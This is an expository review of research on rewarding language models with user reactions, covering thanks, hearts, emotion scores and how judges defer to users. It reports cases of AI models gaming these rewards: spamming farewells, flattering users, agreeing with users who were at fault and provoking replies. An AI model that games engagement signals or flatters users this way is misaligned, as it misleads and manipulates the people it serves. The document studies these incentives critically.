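In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's follow-up without a judge or written hint. They observe that a model often gives a better answer after seeing the user's complaint, and they train it to give that answer in the first place. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output produced with more information.

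Let x be the conversation so far, y the assistant's message and o the user's next message. The system shows the model x again, together with o, which it labels as a future message that should guide the answer. For each token yᵢ of the original message it computes

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

If a token has probability 0.2 without the follow-up and 0.05 with it, A is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, receives "YES, water is wet." and complains. The complaint lowers A for the unnecessary words but not for "YES". When the next message is unrelated to the answer, A stays close to zero.

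Kleine Buening and colleagues ran their main experiment on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which yielded about 50,000 sets of x, y and o. WildFeedback is a subset of WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models. It contains roughly 3% of WildChat, selected because the users express dissatisfaction or ask for revisions. A second run used 14,000 conversations picked at random.

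| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved slightly on most tests. When the team instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant messages in the same data, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains must come from the users' replies rather than the assistant messages.

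The gains are modest, but they come from raw, unlabeled conversations. None of these benchmarks measures sycophancy. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, hardly changed.

In this experiment, the users' feelings could affect what the model learned, but the model could not benefit from changing them. The users had replied to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and those replies were fixed text, so the new model's messages could not affect the users' state of mind. If users had praised the older models for agreeing with them, the new model could still learn to agree. The same method can also run live, with an update after each reply, and the model's messages can then affect the user's state of mind.

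### Does the method maximise what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect their method to serve users. They suppose that each user has a latent reward, an unobserved measure of how much that user values a message. Under two assumptions that they call idealised, the method increases this reward, apart from a correction term.

The first assumption is that users choose replies according to how much they value them. If r(x, y, o) is the value of reply o after message y, then

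p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

where p(o | x) is how likely the reply is before the message is taken into account, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second is that the model treats the reply as evidence about its own message and applies Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

Averaged over the user's possible replies, the log-ratio for the whole message is then

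r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over those replies.

The correction term is a problem because Z depends on the message. If a better answer increases r(x, y, o) by one for every possible reply, then r(x, y) and log Z(x, y) both go up by one. The difference stays the same, so the improvement adds no reward even though the user would value it whatever they wrote next.

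An intermediate step of the derivation shows that the quantity equals the average of log [p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)], which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's replies to this message and their replies in general. It therefore measures how far the message shifts the user's reply, in any direction. Suppose the user replies with either thanks or a complaint, and the two are equally common overall. A message that draws thanks 90% of the time scores about 0.37, the same as one that draws complaints 90% of the time, while a message that leaves the odds even scores zero.

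Real models don't follow the second assumption. After the complaint about YES or NO, Bayes' rule would make the wordy answer more likely, since wordy answers provoke such complaints. The actual model treats the complaint as an instruction and makes the wordy answer less likely. This is why the method works, but it also means that we can learn little from the proof about whom the method benefits and have to rely on the experiments for that.

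The live experiments concern users' taste in how answers are written. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies. The trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. When the experimenters reversed the user's preference, the model soon reversed its style. In another test, one of the simulated users disliked filler praise and the model learned to leave it out, so learning from replies need not produce flattery if users object to it.

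The user's reaction nearly settles whether an answer is good when the question is one of taste, but not when it is about tenancy law. The comparisons do not separate these two cases, because the judge in these tests was told to consider only style and ignore factual correctness. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, so the assistant again had no user state to change.

### From cheerful replies to emotion scores

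In other systems, changing how the user feels is the stated aim. In an early example, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a chatbot "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions" in people. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 small chatbots. The reward combined several measures of the user's replies, including positive sentiment, the number of words typed and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". It also included a bonus when the chatbot asked questions. The algorithm gave the chatbot's messages credit for later reactions as well as the next one.

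Without a penalty for drifting from ordinary language, the chatbot asked a question every turn and used as many words as it could. With the penalty, it became polite, cheerful and supportive. The version trained only on users' sentiment got an average quality rating of 2.47 out of 7, compared with 2.14 for the version trained on users' votes, although the margins of error overlap. Jaques and colleagues took this as evidence that replies are a more practical signal than votes, which users seldom cast. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, however, they report that chatbots trained with reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions than the original chatbot but no better quality ratings.

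Newer systems read emotion directly from a simulated user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that gives each user a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. After every assistant message, the simulator reasons about how the message made the user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes a reply to match. The reward for the conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100.

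The simulated user's state sets the score directly, so this is a rater-based reward even though no human takes part. The designers call the score verifiable because the simulator gives reasons for every change, which refer to the user's character, situation and aims. Nothing outside the simulation checks these reasons. To support the simulator, the designers cite earlier work in which its scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

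On a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulator, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen's mathematics score fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. During training, the model used more praise and more of what the designers call deep empathy, while advice remained rare. On average, advice lowered users' emotion scores at the start of training but raised them by the end, so the model seems to have learned when to offer it.

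Whether this is desirable depends on what the user wants. For someone who needs to be heard, a better mood is a fair measure of help. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong, and in another 66 the user wants help with self-reflection. But in another 66, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the assistant to agree. Because the reward measures how the user feels at the end, agreeing can raise it even if the user was partly to blame. The designers tested the trained model's general abilities in mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not its honesty.

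Training results also depend on how demanding the simulated users are. The designers built a more demanding version of the simulator that hid its wishes and rejected most attempts at support. It accepted 33.1% of the assistant's strategies, while the original accepted 52.4% and often responded well to general encouragement. Even on a test with equally demanding users, the model trained with the demanding version scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the model trained with the original. The designers suggest that strict users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. A developer who picks a simulator by training results alone may therefore end up with simulated users who are easy to please.

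### Credit for each change in the user

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, also reward each message for its own effect on the user. Their simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, the strength of the user's negative emotion, a, and the quality of the relationship with the assistant, t. The reward for an individual message is

r = ½ × (−Δa / 100) + ½ × (Δt / 100)

where Δ is the change after that message. A message does well if it makes the user less upset or more trusting.

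The conversation as a whole gets a separate score. For each of the two numbers, 0 means no change from the start, +1 means the user reached a realistic target, and −1 means the conversation broke down. The outcome reward is the average of the two. It stops rising once the user reaches the target, which limits the reward for making someone ever happier.

The algorithm then adjusts the credit for each message:

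credit = outcome advantage + 15 × (r − average r in the conversation)

The outcome advantage compares the conversation's score with those of other attempts at the same scenario. If three messages have r values of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.01, their average is 0.02, and the adjustments are 1.20, −1.05 and −0.15. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between messages without changing the total. The message that moved the user's state furthest in the desired direction gets the most credit.

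Training with this method raised Qwen3-8B's average from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 100 means reaching every target. Training without the credit for individual messages raised it only to −4.9. Under a second, independent simulator, the full method raised the average from −23.7 to +16.6. The trained model's scores dropped most under the second simulator in scenarios about comfort and rapport, which suggests that it had partly adapted to the first simulator specifically. More than 4,000 human comparisons produced a ranking of existing models similar to the simulators', but Zhu and colleagues report no such comparisons for the trained models.

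Besides comforting people, the assistant has to start a conversation and build rapport with a stranger in some scenarios, and regain trust after its own mistake in others. In the "Defense" scenarios, it has to refuse an angry user's demands while staying kind. All 15 existing models scored below zero on these, meaning that the user ended up worse off than at the start. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −21.4 to +0.2. However, the score measures only the user's emotion and the relationship, not whether the assistant refused, so giving in doesn't lower the score unless the simulator's instructions make the user react badly to it.

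## Reward models trained to predict user reactions

A live reply can score only the message that the user saw. Developers who want to compare many possible messages can use old reactions as labels instead. They collect past conversations, label each assistant message by how the user reacted to it, and train a reward model to predict the label from the text. The reward model can then score new messages that no user has read. Its score is

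r(h, m) = P(reaction | h, m)

where h is the conversation so far and m is the new assistant message.

No user reads m during training, so m can't change anyone's state of mind or draw a reply, as it would on the path m₁ → s → u₂ → T → R. The reward can still reflect how messages affect users, because the people who supplied the labels had read the messages they reacted to and been affected by them. If flattery made them grateful, a model that predicts their reactions well will give flattery a high score.

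### Meta's model of heart reactions

The Meta AI chatbot lets users press and hold a message to attach a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts partly because of a link with continued use. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted messages on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

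The team took one million messages and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the assistant's response and a label of 1 or 0. The team trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

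The team then trained a larger Llama 3 model on three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from reward models based on expert annotators' choices and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward, predicted hearts, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

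| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% rise is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

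Both heart-trained versions did worse on helpfulness and safety. Safety fell partly because users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the heart model gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only a little, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of its messages hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after every message. Both heart-trained versions ended their messages with a question about half as often as the baseline. Many such questions are courtesies like "How can I help you further?", but a question about the tenant's carpet would also come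 at the end of a message.

The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style. They thought the moderate version was a healthy balance, and they limited the farewells by adjusting the weight on hearts.

### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A satisfied user who is about to leave tends to get a farewell and to give a heart, but the farewell may not be the reason for the heart. The heart model learned only the correlation, so the policy could raise its score by saying goodbye to people who didn't want to leave.

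The farewells earned reward because of an error in the heart model's predictions, and they probably pleased nobody who wanted to keep talking. The cheerful tone did draw more hearts from real users, especially in emotional conversations, so the heart model seems to have predicted correctly that users would approve of warmth.

Better statistics can help with the first problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a user likes an answer from whether the user is inclined to act on it, for instance by copying the text. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual chat, however much they enjoy it. A missing reaction is therefore weak evidence of dislike. In Meta's data, where 99.9% of messages had no heart, users must have liked many of the messages labeled 0.

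Their method estimates both probabilities. Suppose it gives an answer a 60% chance of pleasing the user and a 10% chance that the user is inclined to copy text. If the user does not copy it, the chance that they liked it is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.57

so the method counts the answer as 57% liked instead of disliked. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this on datasets with known preferences, from which they simulated the missing feedback. A correction of this kind might reduce the reward for farewells by recognising that people give hearts more freely when they leave. It would not reduce the reward for flattery, because a flattered user may really like the message.

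Han and colleagues suggest another remedy, counting predicted hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. This would probably stop an assistant from saying goodbye every turn, but it would stop flattery only where the helpfulness score reflects the loss of quality.

A heart is a button press, like a thumbs-up, so unlike the tenant's "Thank you", it never appears in the transcript that a judge reads. But the lesson also applies to written replies, because the reward model learns from a text and a label in either case. Written thanks, like hearts, tend to come when a satisfied user is leaving. Developers can replace the heart with a label for thanks and keep the rest of the procedure. Han and colleagues list the sentiment of the user's next message among the signals that their method could use, and *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on labels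 drawn from follow-up messages.

### What different reactions reward

The choice of which reaction to predict strongly affects what the assistant does. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, and the users' replies to them. Each classifier predicted one feature of the next reply, such as its length or whether it expressed joy. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared the selected messages with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled the chatbots' behaviour.

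| Predicted feature of the user's reply | Lead over the original in human comparisons | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive sentiment, at least 5 words | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
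| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial and unfriendly messages scored well because they provoke people into replying again. The selection used only a classifier trained on old conversations, so a reward model can favour messages that work by upsetting people even when no user is present. Each percentage is based on only 200 messages, so the smaller differences mean little.

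The joy classifier halved the share of controversial messages, but Pang and colleagues caution that avoiding controversy may also prevent serious discussion, for example of social injustice. An assistant rewarded for a joyful next reply has an incentive not to tell the tenant that the deposit is probably lost.

Companies have a commercial reason to use predictions of user reactions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model, trained on signals from users' behaviour, that filtered a chatbot's candidate messages. Conversations became up to 70% longer in live tests, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

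Behaviour further in the future is harder to predict. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how much a user would write over the rest of the conversation, but dropped the idea because their classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on a two-way choice. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, had a similar problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 kinds of user behaviour, including appreciation, agreement, complaints and whether the user comes back days later. The predicted chance of a return barely differed between candidate messages, so it gave little guidance, while predictions about more immediate behaviour gave much more.

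In simulated conversations, rewarding user agreement alone produced 95% as much gain in predicted retention as rewarding a mix of 26 signals. Policies that optimized for agreement and appreciation also drew shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues attribute this to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer who looked only at the distress figures would mistake the reduced disclosure for recovery.

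The mix of 26 signals, which also rewarded signs such as new insight, raised appreciation without a significant change in distress. A policy trained on the mixed reward improved retention among real users. Predicting several reactions at once therefore lets developers notice when one improves at the expense of another, but they still have to decide which changes in users are desirable.

### Predicting what a user would say next

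A reward model of this kind doesn't need any recorded reactions. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) uses an ordinary chat model to estimate how probable certain user replies become after an answer. The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: whether the answer shows understanding, whether it is engaging and whether it follows instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is one of the positive replies, and "That makes no sense!" is one of the negative ones. For each quality, the score is

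score = average of log P(f⁺ | h, m) − average of log P(f⁻ | h, m)

where f⁺ stands for the positive replies and f⁻ for the negative ones. The final score is the average over the three qualities. If the positive replies have an average log-probability of −12 and the negative ones −15, the answer scores 3.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model, this score picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time on average across eight datasets. Using only the positive replies reduced the accuracy to 54.7%, close to chance. The probability of praise alone, at least as this model estimates it, seems to be a poor measure of quality. Training the same model with the full score raised its result on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 28.7 to 33.2.

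The researchers also fine-tuned the chat model on 100,000 pieces of written feedback, which raised the accuracy to 71.0%. The feedback came from third-party evaluators, and another language model had rewritten it in the first person to sound like a user, so the score represents an evaluator's reaction rather than a user's. A tenant who doesn't know the law may well answer "That makes perfect sense!" to a confident mistake, and an accurate model of tenants would predict that reply. A model trained on an evaluator's comments may predict an objection that no real tenant would have made, so it can provide a better reward on questions of fact even though it simulates the user less realistically.

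### Rewarding predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* proposes using prediction to remove the incentive to manipulate users. Its example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. If real clicks are the reward, the recommender can gain by making users more emotional, since emotional users may be easier to predict. The paper proposes training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then brings no extra reward, because the prediction doesn't depend on them. The recommender still has a reason to offer posts that the user wants.

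The proposal requires the model to predict whether the original user would click, without including the effects of posts the user has read since. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it individually.

Training on isolated messages works better for clicks than for thanks. People decide whether to click before they read a post, so a click mostly reflects interests they already have, though the headline can influence them too. They write thanks after reading the assistant's whole message, which may already have flattered or alarmed them. Training on isolated messages would remove the influence of earlier messages, but not that of the message the model is scoring.

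In the earlier example of honesty and flattery, an accurate model of user reactions scores each message by its chance of drawing thanks. The honest message gets 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, so flattery scores higher, as it would with live users. Now suppose someone had described both messages to the user beforehand, and the user's approval would have matched their quality. A model of that earlier judgment would give the honest message 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6.

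Improving the accuracy of a reaction model doesn't solve this. If the model is exact, each message has the same expected reward whether the reaction comes from the model or from a live user, so the best policy for a given prompt is also the same. The training diagram no longer has a path through a real user's state, so it doesn't meet the criterion for a control incentive. Yet the trained assistant will flatter real users as much as one trained on live users would, and changing them is now a side effect of pursuing the predicted reaction.

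Using predicted user reactions removes the reward for effects that last beyond one reaction if the prompts are fixed text and the model predicts only the immediate reaction. In the same example, flattery then increases the total reward only if the reaction weight is above 0.5, however long the user would have stayed pleased. Meta's heart training met both conditions. If a model predicts reactions over several later messages, as the one for Ash does, its labels can reflect the longer effects, so the model can reward them again.

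### Histories and personas

The reward model also reads the conversation so far, including the user's earlier messages. Suppose a delighted user gives thanks after 60% of answers and a neutral user after 30%, whatever the answer says. When the history is fixed text, a delighted user raises every candidate answer's reward equally, so the increase cancels out when the algorithm compares candidates. But if the policy wrote the earlier answers itself, it can delight the user first and earn an extra 0.3 in reward on each later answer. The first message then affects the predicted reaction to the second through the user's state and reply, even though nobody reacts to the second message during scoring.

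The labels can contain the same confusion. Han and colleagues note that when a user reacts at the end of a long conversation, it is hard to tell whether the last message, an earlier one or something the user wrote caused the reaction. Their heart model takes up to ten turns of history as input, so it can learn that certain moods lead to hearts.

Basing the reward on what a user wanted before the current conversation seems closer to the condition in *Agent Incentives*. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try something similar at Meta in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using conversations from WildChat. A language model reads a user's past messages and writes a persona, which lists up to five points about how that user likes the assistant to respond. The policy writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing general-purpose reward model uses the persona to score them. Training then makes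 the policy prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The reward model was not itself trained to predict reactions, so past reactions affect the score only through the persona.

In tests on held-out conversations, a language-model judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. It found that the trained model's answers suited the user's persona better 61.0% of the time, against 52.7% for a model trained on the same prompts without personas and 38.2% for the untrained model. For following instructions, the figures were 46.8%, 43.3% and 30.6%. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 74.0% of the time.

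Personas may also offset the influence of momentary reactions. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual, humorous one, whereas training on heart reactions pushed Meta's assistant towards cheerfulness. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different chatbots for different purposes, but occasional hearts may be a poor guide to what most people want most of the time.

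Jin and colleagues also use individual follow-up messages. When a user asks for a correction, a model revises the earlier answer, and training favours the revision. The method raised simulated overall user ratings by more than 20 points when a reward model filtered the revisions, but by 2.5 points without the filter. Some of the feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request.

In these experiments, the policy could not influence the personas, because the users had written their messages to older models. It can influence them if the assistant keeps learning from its own users, as Jin and colleagues recommend. After months of hearing from the assistant that landlords cheat, the tenant may write in a way that produces the persona "wants blunt answers that take the user's side". The assistant then earns a reward for satisfying a preference it helped create, even though the persona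 predates the current message.

Repeated training of this kind already happens at a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with fresh user data for each generation after launch. The team tried models that predict whether users will continue the conversation, react with an emoji or write feedback. They used only predicted continuation and thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. Trained annotators' preferences remained the main reward because user signals were noisy, and the team says how to use those signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

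If each new reward model learns from the previous assistant's users, it becomes hard to tell what those users were like before the assistant influenced them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that after repeated retraining, a system may predict its users better because it has learned about them or because it has changed them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem with requests, in which a model can improve its score by leading users to ask for things it already does well. Both kinds of change can enter the new reward model's training data as ordinary preferences.

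*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating the change directly, by training a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. It suggests that designers could treat the shifts that would happen without any recommender as safe. The method predicted users' responses well in simulations, where the researchers knew how preferences changed. For a chat assistant, developers would need to know how people's wishes develop without its influence, and logs of its own conversations are poor evidence of this.

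## How much user reactions move a judge's score

OpenClaw-RL's judge and Meta's heart model reward user reactions on purpose. Many judges of whole conversations serve a different purpose. In *RankJudge* (2026), for example, a language model reads two conversations and picks the one with the better assistant. One assistant has given exactly one poor response, and the judge has to find it and name the type of flaw. The prompt's general instructions don't mention the user's thanks or complaints, but the judge still reads them.

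The earlier example of honesty and flattery showed that the incentive depends on the reaction weight, w. Nobody appears to have published a test that measures w directly by changing only the user's reactions in a transcript. Several studies come close, though some are weak evidence about a judge who only reads the transcript.

### Ratings with and without the user's reply

A simple test is to compare ratings made with and without the user's next reply. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* with 100 movie recommendations, each from a different conversation. Crowdworkers and a language model rated every recommendation from 0 to 100 for relevance, usefulness, interestingness and the quality of its explanation. Seeing the reply changed the ratings, especially the crowdworkers' ratings of usefulness and interestingness and the language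 model's ratings of interestingness and relevance.

Some of this influence is legitimate. If the user replies that they have already seen the film, the recommendation was no use to them, and an outside reader could not have known that without the reply. The instructions also told crowdworkers to rely on the reply when they rated usefulness, so the change in that rating doesn't show how they would rate without that instruction.

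Crowdworkers agreed with each other more when they saw the reply, especially if the request was vague. *Beyond Turing* (2019) reports much higher agreement in four other datasets. But higher agreement doesn't show that the ratings are more accurate. If every rater copied the user's verdict, they would agree perfectly, but they would also all accept the tenant's "I knew it" as proof of a point of law, even though the tenant had needed to ask about it.

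Comparing a judge's scores with and without the user's reply can't isolate the effect of the user's reaction, because hiding the reply removes the facts and the next request along with the feeling.

### Deference to speakers

In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model judges a claim differently when a person makes it. They presented each claim in two ways. In the first, the model decided whether a statement was correct. In the second, Speaker 1 asked a question, Speaker 2 answered with the same claim, and the model decided whether Speaker 2 was correct. GPT-4o-mini rejected the statement that there is strong evidence for the health benefits of moderate wine drinking, but accepted the claim when Speaker 2 made it.

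Their measure, the Dialogic Deference Score, combines four accuracies:

DDS = (A(correct speakers) − A(true statements)) − (A(incorrect speakers) − A(false statements))

Suppose a model correctly judges 60% of true statements and 80% of false ones, but 75% of correct speakers and 65% of incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 15 points higher for correct speakers than for true statements and 15 points lower for incorrect speakers than for false statements, so its score is 15 − (−15) = 30 points. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this change because average accuracy is 70% for both statements and speakers. A positive score means the model agrees more readily with speakers than with statements, and a negative score means it agrees less readily.

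| Model | DDS on nine question sets | DDS on Reddit disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.6 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.5 | +31.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +23.1 | +86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +29.9 | +68.6 |

The disputes are 280 real conversations from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The researchers took the most popular comment as the right answer and reversed it for the other party, which is a rough standard. Even so, every model deferred most in these emotional conversations. GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science questions, which is in the opposite direction from deference.

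A separate experiment changed only the speakers' labels. GPT-4o-mini's score was 17.7 points higher when Speaker 2 was labelled "User" instead of "LLM". Among the explanations for verdicts that had shifted towards agreement, a model classified 26.9% as defending the speaker's feelings or situation instead of checking the claim.

These results are fairly relevant to a fixed judge, because the model reads an exchange between other people and so has no user to please. However, they concern the speaker who makes a claim, whereas in the tenant's conversation the assistant makes the claim and the tenant endorses it. The endorsement might make a judge less likely to reject the claim, and an objection might make it more likely to, but none of the experiments included a listener who reacted. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and a current judge may defer more or less.

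Kim and Khashabi (2025) ran an experiment on objections in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They gave eight language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and collected cases in which two models disagreed. Each model then received the other's full argument, either as a user's reply to its answer or side by side with its answer and an instruction to pick the more accurate one.

On average, the models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a reply and 43.6% of the time when they saw both answers side by side. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the largest gaps (86.0% as a reply, 56.5% side by side). GPT-4o mini was the exception and adopted the opposing answer more often in the side-by-side comparison (46.1% versus 37.6%). The side-by-side comparison also made the models better at telling good objections from bad ones.

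A blunt reply that gave no reasons, such as "The answer should be C", succeeded 84.5% of the time and made models give up 75.7% of their correct answers. A formal version that gave only the opposing answer succeeded 24.1% of the time, but it also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, so tone was not the only difference.

In the reply condition, the user speaks to the model about its own answer. A fixed judge reads the objection as part of someone else's conversation, which is closer to the side-by-side condition, except that the judge still knows which answer the user prefers. The experiment can't show how much of the 12.5-point gap comes from being addressed, which doesn't apply to a fixed judge, and how much comes from knowing the user's opinion, which does.

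*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether models acting as judges change their verdicts when challenged. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the better of two responses in 100 pairs. They changed 2 of 200 verdicts when given the same prompt again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. When a follow-up message contained an argument for the response they had rejected, they changed 49% of their verdicts, and 74% if the message cited experts who disagreed.

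In a second version, the follow-up favoured one of the responses regardless of the judge's first choice. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they moved away from the favoured response about as often as towards it. Being challenged seems to have affected their verdicts more than the opinion in the challenge did. A judge that reads a transcript and gives one score is never challenged, so the 49% figure is a poor guide to how much user reactions move its score. A more useful result is that verdicts on which the two judges had initially disagreed changed 75% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. A user's reaction may likewise have most influence where the quality of an answer is hard to judge.

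The choice of judge model probably matters too. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 52 models relied more on the user's earlier statements or on their own. Among open-weight models, those tuned to follow instructions significantly favoured the user, while reasoning models did so only weakly. In controlled training runs, human preference data increased the bias and examples of step-by-step reasoning reduced it. A fixed judge wrote none of the transcript, so it has no statements of its own to weigh against the user's. But if preference training makes models side with users in general, a judge trained this way could give their reactions more weight.

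### Satisfaction estimators

Some systems use reactions by design because they are meant to estimate how satisfied the user is. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) built one called PRAISE in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*. A language model proposes short descriptions of what satisfied or dissatisfied users do, and another model writes five example messages for each description. PRAISE scores how relevant each description is to a real user's message by adding up the message's similarity to the five examples. A simple statistical model then uses these scores to classify the user as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. PRAISE keeps a description only if it improves predictions on conversations that people have labelled.

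In one published example, the assistant says the user's preferred dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you. PRAISE classifies the user as satisfied, and the most relevant description, with a score of 1.73, is "User says 'Thank you'". But the user got no booking and may have said thank you only to be polite. PRAISE was still more accurate than earlier methods on three datasets, at 60% to 66%.

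*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used similar cues to study 378 programming conversations. A language model scored the assistant's responses from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction, and people who reviewed the scores agreed with them in over 87% of cases. The reviewers treated thanks in the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction, and words such as "no" and "don't" or an error report as signs of dissatisfaction. They also considered the quality of the response, so their agreement doesn't show how much the model relied on the same cues.

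Thanks are reasonable evidence of satisfaction. But if a developer used a satisfaction estimator as the fixed judge, the reaction weight would be high from the start, and an assistant could raise its score by getting users to thank it after a failed booking.

### The reaction-swap test

A reaction-swap test would measure the weight in five steps:

1. Collect conversations with good and bad answers, and establish which answers are right.
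2. Write a thankful, a neutral and a complaining version of each user reply. Keep the facts, the next request and all the assistant's messages the same.
3. Have a person or another model check that the versions differ only in the reaction and that each one fits the conversation.
4. Score every version separately, several times, with the prompt that the judge uses in training.
5. For each conversation, subtract the score of the neutral version from the scores of the other two, and average the differences.

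For thanks, the result is

w = average of [S(thankful) − S(neutral)]

where S is a conversation's average score over the repeated runs. Because both versions contain the same assistant messages, differences in the quality of the answers cancel out.

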